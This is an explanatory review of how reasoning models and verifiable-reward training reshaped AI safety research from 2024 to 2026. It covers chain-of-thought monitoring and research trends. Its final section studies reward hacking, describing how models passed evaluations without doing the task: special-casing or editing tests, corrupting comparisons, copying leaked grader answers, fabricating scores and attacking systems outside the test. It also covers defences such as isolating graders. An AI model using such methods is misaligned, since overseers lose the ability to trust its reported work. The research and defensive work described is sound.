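# How reasoning models and verifiable-reward training changed AI safety research, 2024 to 2026

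## From human feedback to rewards a program can check

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then train it further to behave usefully. For several years, the best-known method for this further training rewarded the model based on human preferences. Starting in September 2024, the leading developers added training on tasks where a program can check the answer. They used it to build reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out extended reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning text is called the chain of thought (CoT), whether it comes before an answer or between two actions.

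Chains of thought are older than reasoning models. Users of earlier models could get one by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which often improved the answers. Reasoning models added large-scale training that made the chains of thought longer and more likely to lead to correct answers.

### Rewards from human preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model of human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers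 trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the language model (the "policy") to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

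A reward model estimates what people prefer, and people disagree. Agreement among these contractors was about 73%. With enough training, a policy will also find ways to earn reward that the designers did not intend, without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek encountered it while training its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising while results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. Developers usually try to limit reward hacking by penalizing the policy for drifting away from a reference model, typically the one it started as. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ.

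### A program in the reward model's place

A program can check the results of some tasks, such as arithmetic problems with known answers or code that comes with tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verifier, the program or procedure that decides whether an attempt earns reward. In Tülu 3, the verifier returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, where the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a short program can test, such as a word limit.

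DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, went through the same kind of loop at a larger scale. One training step ran like this:

1. The system drew 32 questions in mathematics, coding and logic.
2. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at each question, with some randomness so that the attempts differed. Each attempt had its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another.
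3. The verifier scored every attempt. For mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran the program against prepared test cases. Using the tags correctly earned a further reward.
4. The training algorithm made the better attempts at each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps.

The last item on that list needs a definition of "better". PPO gets one from a value model, another network about as large as the policy, which estimates how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at one question and takes their average reward as the yardstick. An attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage

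*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 of them pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, in its population form, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The same sum for other pass counts gives:

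| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) filters out such problems. GRPO therefore depends on problems that the model already solves sometimes, and on many attempts at each. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than RLHF with a reward model does.

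GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate ideas, though people often mention them together. DeepSeekMath first used GRPO with a learned reward model, and Tülu 3 used PPO with a verifier. R1-Zero combined GRPO with rule-based rewards.

### Why the reasoning changes when only the answer earns reward

R1-Zero's reward took no account of the chain of thought apart from the tags. Basic GRPO computes one advantage for a whole attempt and applies it to every token. Training therefore makes every sentence of reasoning in a passing attempt more likely, including useless ones, and makes a sound derivation less likely if a slip in its last line leads to a wrong answer. Over many thousands of attempts, these errors should mostly average out, so that training favours the kinds of reasoning that tend to end in a pass. The reward thus shapes the reasoning indirectly, through the answer.

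That was enough to produce long and fairly careful reasoning. DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a pretrained model and gave it no worked examples to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. It also began mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which nothing in the reward discouraged.

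DeepSeek shaped the reasoning of R1, the version for users, more directly than that of R1-Zero. Before reinforcement learning, it trained R1 on some of R1-Zero's reasoning that annotators had rewritten in a conversational style, and on more examples that a language model wrote in the same style. During reinforcement learning, it rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the target language, though this slightly reduced performance. A reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning along with the answer. DeepSeek warned that R1's vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering and may win unwarranted trust from users. The "I" and "hmm" in an R1 transcript are therefore weak evidence of how the model arrives at its answers.

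OpenAI set itself a stricter rule. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has always tried to optimise the outcomes of reasoning and leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

### From o1 to software agents

OpenAI released the first public reasoning model, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with a single attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem. The announcement did not include the training recipe, and users saw only a summary of the reasoning. Pachocki dates the company's first convincing internal results to mid-2023.

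Tülu 3 followed in November 2024 with a recipe that others could copy, though its gains were modest. Verifiable rewards raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 84.3 to 87.6. Its average over a broad set of benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its average on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. That training limited responses to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 arrived in January 2025, and the later part of R1-Zero's training allowed responses of up to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek put the cost of everything after pretraining at $294,000 in rented computing time and released the models publicly.

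These were mostly single questions with single answers. Developers next put models to work in computing environments, where an agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could search the web and run Python in the middle of its chain of thought, according to its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. SWE-RL, an early project on software repair, used GRPO with a simple rule that compared a model's fix with the one programmers had made. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SWE-RL scored 41.0% on a human-verified set of real software issues. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) describes training on the agent's full sequence of actions. Each batch contained 16 issues with 64 attempts at each, and the reward came from compilation errors and test results.

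On long tasks, one small mistake can make an entire attempt fail, so few attempts pass, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which none do. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving snapshots of the agent's context and environment partway through an attempt, then starting new attempts from them. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way beat standard GRPO by 13.9 points on three long-horizon coding benchmarks, and each training step took 39.5% less time.

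OpenAI has retired two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from its developer service and deprecated a third, o1. According to Pachocki, reasoning models in late 2026 operate computers through their graphical interfaces, collaborate with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. Pachocki also describes them as a fast-growing part of the economy and a clear new danger to computer security.

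### Four features that matter for safety

A verifier tests a proxy for the task, so an attempt can earn the reward without doing the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable by defining a reward hack as an attempt whose proxy reward is 1 and whose true reward is 0. The paper argues that in mathematics, matching the answer is so close to the real objective that it leaves no loophole, whereas a coding agent with access to the test files has an obvious one. Tests are approximations even when nobody tampers with them. DeepSeek could not get the original test cases for the 7,655 contest problems it had collected, so it had a language model write programs to generate new ones, then filtered the cases using submissions known to be right or wrong. The company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack them in large-scale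 training. That is a good argument against reward models, but it does not show that using programs to assign rewards is safe. Tülu 3's developers used only a verifier and still saw average scores fall as the policy moved far from its starting point.

Safety researchers welcomed readable reasoning. OpenAI (2024) explained in o1's system card that a model's "latent thinking" had previously been available only as activations, large blocks of numbers from which researchers could extract simple concepts. A chain of thought is mostly ordinary language, so a monitor could search it for much more complex behaviour, provided that the text accurately reflects the model's thinking, which OpenAI called an open research question. Pachocki is optimistic because outcome-only training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought, although rewarding the answer still influences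 that text indirectly.

Long tasks add another risk, because a harmful step can do damage long before any final check. *T1* (2026) trains an agent in the Linux terminal, where commands can have irreversible side effects. It describes tasks in which the agent may have to search hundreds of code changes for the one that introduced a defect, fix the defect, rebuild the software and prove that the fix works. The stated aim is agents "acting on consequential infrastructure".

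Developers also apply more optimisation than they did with RLHF. For the largest InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero at 3.75%, which is higher but still small. They report much steeper growth in frontier models, with reinforcement learning compute rising more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and by a similar amount between two generations of xAI's Grok. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift from ever-larger pretraining to large amounts of reinforcement learning. It is less clear how far this shift should go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of computing for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as models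 grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters, but these models are tiny by current standards.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, while R1-Zero trained on rule-based rewards for all 10,400 steps. DeepSeek also set the KL penalty's weight to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty no longer kept the model close to its starting point.

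## What researchers expected of o1 and how their work then shifted

Safety researchers disagreed about o1 from the start. Some focused on its training method, which would reward any reasoning that worked, whether or not people could follow it, while others focused on the fact that the model did more of its thinking in text, where people could check it. Over the next year, research on models' written reasoning grew from almost nothing to a recognised specialism, though it remained a small share of the field's publications.

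### Demski's objection and the replies

Demski (2024), in *o1 is a bad idea*, argued that o1 made language models less safe than they might otherwise have been. Earlier chatbots had learned human concepts from human writing and, in Demski's view, were mostly doing what they appeared to be doing. For example, GPT-4 does not propose turning the solar system into paperclips when a user asks for a plan to make them. Demski considered the models' concepts useful but rough copies of human ones, which might stop matching them under heavy optimisation. More reinforcement learning would apply that optimisation, so developers would have to specify what they value much more exactly.

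Demski also expected the reasoning to become harder to read. Nobody had trained GPT-4 to prompt itself cleverly, so when step-by-step reasoning improved its answers, the plain meaning of the words was probably responsible. The training behind o1 rewards any text that leads to better answers, which could include better reasoning but also "subtle styles of self-prompting", wordings that steer the model for reasons no reader would notice. Demski wrote that o1 could, in principle, learn "a new internal language". The post quoted AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that you can tell the reinforcement learning is working properly when models stop using English in their chain of thought.

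One remedy is to reward reasoning that people can understand, but a commenter on the post thought this would only stop the text from looking strange, because the reward could miss subtle patterns hidden in ordinary sentences. Having another model paraphrase the reasoning might scramble such patterns, but only if that model could vary the wording enough and the text could not steer it.

Another commenter ranked four designs from safest to least safe:

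1. Pretrained models with a little RLHF, which ordinary software combines into larger systems.
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with techniques such as paraphrasing to keep the text faithful.
3. The same models without those techniques, whose reasoning drifts into a private jargon.
4. Models that reason in "neuralese", passing vectors forward with no text in between.

The commenter expected capability to rise in the same order, so companies would "gleefully progress down this chain". If enough research on faithful reasoning were done quickly, it might keep them at long chains of thought with protections, perhaps until they reached human-level AI.

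Several commenters were less worried. One thought that reinforcement learning with sparse feedback, where reward arrives only at the end of a long task, would be hopelessly uncompetitive until well after AI had automated alignment research. Someone replied with tasks where it might work, such as finding complete formal proofs, winning text-based games and predicting the output of code. The first commenter then narrowed the claim to tasks lasting one to ten years with no feedback along the way. Someone else noted that o1's training seemed to cover only answering questions, and guessed that any later training of agents would penalise harmful side effects.

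There were also reasons to expect models to keep reasoning in English. A model that backtracks, as o1 seemed to, relies heavily on its pretrained sense of what to try next, which comes from human language. A language invented for mathematics might also stay intelligible, because automatic proof-checking would constrain it. A sceptic countered that Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory is written in something like mathematical English and is still not very intelligible.

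### Kidd's conditional optimism

In a January 2025 post, Ryan Kidd judged inference scaling (spending more computing power while a model answers) to be "weakly positive" for safety. Kidd wrote the post quickly to fill a gap in the curriculum of MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers.

The main reason was oversight, because supervisors can inspect more of a model's thinking if more of it is in readable text. Kidd said this depended on developers avoiding reasoning without language, and that Meta's Coconut, which replaces written reasoning steps with continuous vectors, could be a "tremendous mistake for AI safety".

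Kidd also expected high running costs to provide some extra time. A familiar worry was that a company could train one human-level model and immediately run hundreds of millions of copies. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a single task on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, which made that scenario less plausible. But Kidd also estimated that running costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same task would cost about $3 after three years, so the protection would be temporary.

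Kidd's post originally assumed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would amount to process-based supervision, in which developers reward good steps and not just good results. After a comment by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Kidd added a note withdrawing this claim and saying that more such reinforcement learning would be bad news for safety. The correction looks right given R1-Zero, whose reward ignored everything in the reasoning except the tags.

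### How the predictions fared

Kidd's expectation about oversight has held up best. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says reasoning models change the "black box" problem, in which people see an AI's output but not how it got there, though it adds that a chain of thought is not guaranteed to reflect the model's internal computation. Both publishers represent companies with an interest in this conclusion, but their claim is modest and they state its limits.

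Demski's prediction about language has come true only in part. *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial of an annual review of the field, noted that chains of thought were starting to look odd after reinforcement learning, with fragments such as "marinade marinade marinade". At about the same time, Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, described current models as reasoning in natural language and listed four threats to that, including drift away from legible English and a move to reasoning in vectors. More than a year after o1, Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, was still treating the loss of readable English as something to prevent. Reasoning in vectors, the last stage in the commenter's ranking, had not become the norm.

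Demski had also trusted GPT-4's reasoning more than o1's, but *AI in 2025* quotes rates of after-the-fact rationalisation, where a model justifies an answer it reached some other way, that are mostly lower for reasoning models. The rates were 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5, which are not reasoning models, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned on. However, ChatGPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model either, had a rate of only 0.49%, so some of the gap may reflect stronger models. A test for rationalisation would also be unlikely to catch the hidden self-prompting Demski described.

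The broad claim that this sort of training would stay limited was wrong. By December 2025, Karpathy was calling verifiable-reward training the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The narrower claim, about tasks that last years, has held up better. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that developers run reinforcement learning over a week at most, though that is still far longer than a single mathematics question takes. The guess about side effects looks too hopeful, because a reward based on test results penalises only the side effects that the tests catch.

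The editorial *AI in 2025* judged early claims that reasoning models were safer to be "a mixed bag". It found that the newest models of late 2025 were easier to monitor than older ones, followed instructions better and flattered users less. But they also acted more autonomously, hacked rewards more often and recognised much more often that they were being tested, which makes good results on safety tests harder to trust.

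### Counting research before and after

An annual catalogue of research agendas is the best available measure of how the work changed. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* came out about three months after o1, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025. For many agendas, both editions list papers and posts ("outputs") and estimate staff in full-time equivalents.

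In the 2024 edition, the closest entry to chain-of-thought monitoring was a proposal associated with Kokotajlo. The idea was to shield the part of a model that reasons from the training that makes the model a good agent, and to paraphrase the reasoning to remove hidden messages. The entry listed one output and one full-time equivalent. A year later, chain-of-thought monitoring had its own entry, with 17 outputs, an estimated 10 to 100 staff, and funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

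The table also lists four other areas. AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. Sparse coding is an interpretability method that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The 2025 staff estimate for that area comes from *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website. Post-training alignment covers RLHF and similar methods for adjusting a model's outputs.

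| Area | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful or monitored chains of thought | 1 output, 1 staff | 17 outputs, 10–100 staff |
| AI control | 5 outputs, 9 staff | 22 outputs, 5–50 staff |
| Sparse coding | 17 outputs, 10–50 staff | 44 outputs |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 5 outputs, 10–50 staff | 4 outputs, 2–20 staff |
| Post-training alignment | over 1,000 staff | over 500 staff |

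Chain-of-thought monitoring grew fastest, but it started from so few outputs that the growth ratio means little. Its 17 outputs make up 2% to 3% of the roughly 700 items in the 2025 edition. Sparse coding had more than twice as many, in the same year that Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was giving such work lower priority. Publications lag behind such decisions, so the 2025 count partly reflects what researchers chose to work on in 2024.

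Researchers did much more work on testing models than on reading their reasoning. The entries in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) add up to 183 papers, including 57 on attacking models or provoking bad behaviour, 13 on how well models carry out long tasks autonomously, and 5 on whether they can hide messages or reasoning in their outputs. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge find the truth, had 6 outputs in 2025. The 2024 edition spread debate papers across several entries, so there is no comparable earlier figure.

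The companies also differed. At least four of the 13 outputs that Arb Research lists for OpenAI are about reasoning models or using extra thinking time for safety, while at least two of Google DeepMind's 14 are about monitoring chains of thought.

### Why the counts are only rough

The reviewers, who call themselves non-specialists in almost all of the material, spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. They also searched more thoroughly in 2025, processing every alignment paper on the main preprint server, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. The 2024 edition warned that its list was not exhaustive, particularly for academic work, so some of the growth in the table must come from better searching.

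The categories also changed. The earlier "Faithful CoT through separation and paraphrasing" described one technique, while "chain of thought monitoring" covers a whole subject, including papers that criticise it. A paper can appear under more than one heading, and OpenAI's main paper on monitoring reasoning is listed twice under a single heading, once as the paper and once as the blog post announcing it. The apparent fall in post-training staff is probably not real, because both figures are lower bounds and Arb Research qualifies the later one with "in some sense".

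The review also contained errors. A commenter from the company AE Studio found that the three outputs listed for its own research had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique of the work had a placeholder for a link and did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model was responsible and could not say how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers replied that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. The chain-of-thought entry is less exposed to this problem because many of its titles belong to well-known papers, but a difference of two or three outputs between areas is still too small to be meaningful.

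### What funders and institutes asked for

Funders also supported work beyond reasoning models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its Alignment Project in 2025 with over £15 million. Proposals had to address one of two challenges, neither of which mentioned reasoning models: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or designing systems that do not attempt them. The call ordered its priorities from most theoretical to most empirical. The list in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* begins with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity, economics and game theory.

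UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the safety community underrates, so that list is a poor guide to where most researchers were working. In effect, the institute was funding work that researchers might neglect as they rushed to study current models. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and a total of £27 million. The institute has since closed applications and, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

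Researchers' agendas stayed broad. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) brought together over 300 researchers that December for talks on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), control, cybersecurity, interpretability, benchmarks and governance. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March essay, names reward hacking, dishonesty and adversarial robustness as unsolved. The essay calls for alignment research to move beyond a single model in a single conversation, towards monitoring systems made up of vast numbers of agents. Verifiable-reward training made reward hacking more urgent, but adversarial robustness was a research problem long before o1.

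Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (July 2026) set out international research priorities after a scientific meeting in May. It argued for more investment on the grounds that revenue from frontier models had risen by over 400% in a year and safety incidents were affecting millions of users.

### How much of the shift reasoning models caused

Research on monitoring chains of thought would barely exist in its present form without reasoning models. A joint 2025 paper by researchers from several companies and institutes made it a shared agenda. Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, depends just as much on reasoning models.

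The link is weaker in other areas. The 2024 edition traced the turn towards AI control to the previous year, before o1. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly, was new in 2025 and also had 17 outputs. The basic effect comes from fine-tuning and does not need a reasoning model, although some of those papers study reasoning models or reward hacking. The 11 outputs under "RL safety" are not necessarily a direct response to verifiable rewards, because Arb Research defines that entry to include pessimistic reinforcement learning and methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, both older concerns.

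The 2025 edition notes that OpenAI has named no successor to Superalignment, its former team working on how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Weak-to-strong generalisation was one of that team's projects, so research on it may have declined more because OpenAI reorganised than because of o1.

The field was also growing and changing for other reasons. *AI in 2025* noted "many new people" and associated them with a trend toward work on interactions among many agents, for which the review had added a large new category. High turnover was normal even before reasoning models. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, observed that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the previous five years.

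The influence of verifiable-reward training is hardest to judge in research on agents. The 2024 edition dates "reasoning" to September of that year and "agency" to October, and Gleave (2025), in *AI in 2025*, a talk with the same title as the review's editorial, described reasoning models, coding agents and visible harms such as AI-assisted crime all advancing together. Verifiable rewards helped make agents capable, and so contributed to work on agent safety. But customers and attackers used those agents, and the resulting incidents would have attracted researchers however the models had been trained.

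## Reward hacking in code and math training

Reward hacking has the simplest cause of the problems that verifiable rewards made more urgent: the verifier tests only a proxy for the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents by Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how the proxy and the task can diverge. The team takes a bug that programmers once fixed in a public GitHub project, restores the broken code and asks an agent to repair it. A script then runs tests and returns pass or fail. Before using the script, the team confirms that it fails on the broken code and passes on the programmers' fix. The tests can therefore distinguish those two versions, but they may still accept a bad repair that nobody anticipated, and the script does not check how the agent produced its repair.

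Tests can also reject correct solutions. Some of the team's tasks tested behaviour unrelated to the instructions, or had typos in their expected outputs.

Researchers who test finished models, which no longer receive rewards, usually call the same behaviour cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

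### Ways to pass without doing the task

A model can special-case the tests by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, but does not work on anything else. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also found models writing functions that counted their own calls so they could return a different answer the second time.

Altering the grader is more direct. An agent with the right permissions can edit the test file or the scoring script so that everything passes. It can also corrupt the comparison those files make without editing them. GPT-5 once wrapped a value in an object that counted as equal to any text, which let two contradictory tests both pass.

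In other cases, the model finds a leaked answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. Doing this honestly took about eight steps. The model instead listed the files in its workspace, found one that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two steps.

A model can exploit a weak checker without a leak or any tampering. Thaman gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero a job that ended with training and evaluating a small prediction model. R1-Zero read the checking script and saw that it checked only for three scores in a report and a file containing the model. R1-Zero then made up plausible scores and submitted an empty file.

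Almost all the evidence on reward hacking comes from code. Khalifa and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether it arises naturally in mathematics. A checker that compares only final answers would still give full reward to a lucky guess or a faulty derivation that ends in the correct answer.

### What cheating does to the training signal

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. Suppose that 1 of 8 attempts solves the problem honestly, 2 cheat and pass, and 5 fail. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and each failure gets about −0.77. The verifier rewards all three passes equally, so two thirds of the positive advantage goes to cheating. The honest attempt gets less than half of the +2.65 it would have received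 as the only pass.

Cheating is a bigger problem on tasks that the model cannot solve. Without cheating, all 8 attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing. If 2 attempts cheat and pass, each gets an advantage of +1.73, and no honest attempt is rewarded. Faulty tasks make this more likely. *The Verification Horizon* found that unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks that a model never solved than among tasks it often solved.

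### How often models cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that the leading models were hacking its tests. According to Zhong and colleagues, o3 and other models did so in increasingly sophisticated ways, such as tampering with the timing function to fool the scoring system. Asking them to stop had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's hacking rates for one task under different prompts. The rate was 80% both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat". It was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when the prompt said that the work would help Alzheimer's research. Every rate is a multiple of five, which suggests small samples, so the rise to 95% may be noise.

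ImpossibleBench, published in October 2025, measures cheating more cleanly by making tasks impossible. One version changes one expected output so that a test contradicts the written instructions. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt tells the model to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed. A model can pass only by breaking these rules, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

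Zhong and colleagues built 349 such tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. When one expected test output was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs but 2.9% of the self-contained problems. When the tests contradicted each other, the cheating rates on software repairs were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

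These rates come from tasks that models could not pass honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work. Some of the apparent cheating may also be misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified matching an incorrect test as "backward compatibility", and the researchers could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task.

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks they could complete honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining but was then trained mainly to imitate examples, had a rate of 0.6%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards encourages cheating, though the two models' post-training also differed in other ways.

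Countdown-Code, a March 2026 experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, studied reward hacking during training. Small open models had to combine given numbers to reach a target number. They wrote their answer in one file and a second file tested it, but they could edit both. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with models first trained to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Even so, most of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters now learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated in 96% of its attempts, though Llama 3.1-8B, trained the same way, almost never did.

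The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that relied on cheating rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. In Countdown-Code the model had disabled the test file, whereas on HumanEval models copied expected answers into their programs. This suggests that training taught something more general than one way to cheat, though it doesn't show whether training also leads to other kinds of misconduct. The models were small and the researchers deliberately left the test file open, so the 96% figure does not indicate how commercial systems behave.

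UK AISI studied current commercial models, using tests of hacking skill. In each test a model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within rules about what it could attack. Another AI model then read the record of each run and marked attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

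| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The table counts attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the test, such as the system the model was running on.

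Cheating can also make a model's abilities very hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When it excluded the runs with cheating, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

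Reward hacking seems especially likely on long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to complete them. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's figure that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. They generally did on ImpossibleBench, except that newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. UK AISI found no clear trend across the five models it tested, and Rogero cites the benchmark SpecBench, on which more capable models cheated less.

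### Isolating the grader and hiding the tests

The first defence is to keep the agent away from whatever scores it. Thaman compared an ordinary test environment with one that protected the grading files, checked each step and restricted which files the agent could read. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Protecting the grading process helped most, followed by restricting file access, but the measures worked much better together than any one did alone.

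Making tests read-only stops an agent from rewriting them, but it can still write code that recognises them. In ImpossibleBench, read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Hiding tests removes useful information about what the software should do.

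An agent may also try to see the hidden tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Thaman found a different problem in chained tasks, where exploit rates jumped at the fifth step, the first that the grader checked against data the agent could not see. Thaman attributes the jump to shortcuts becoming more attractive when an agent can no longer check its own work.

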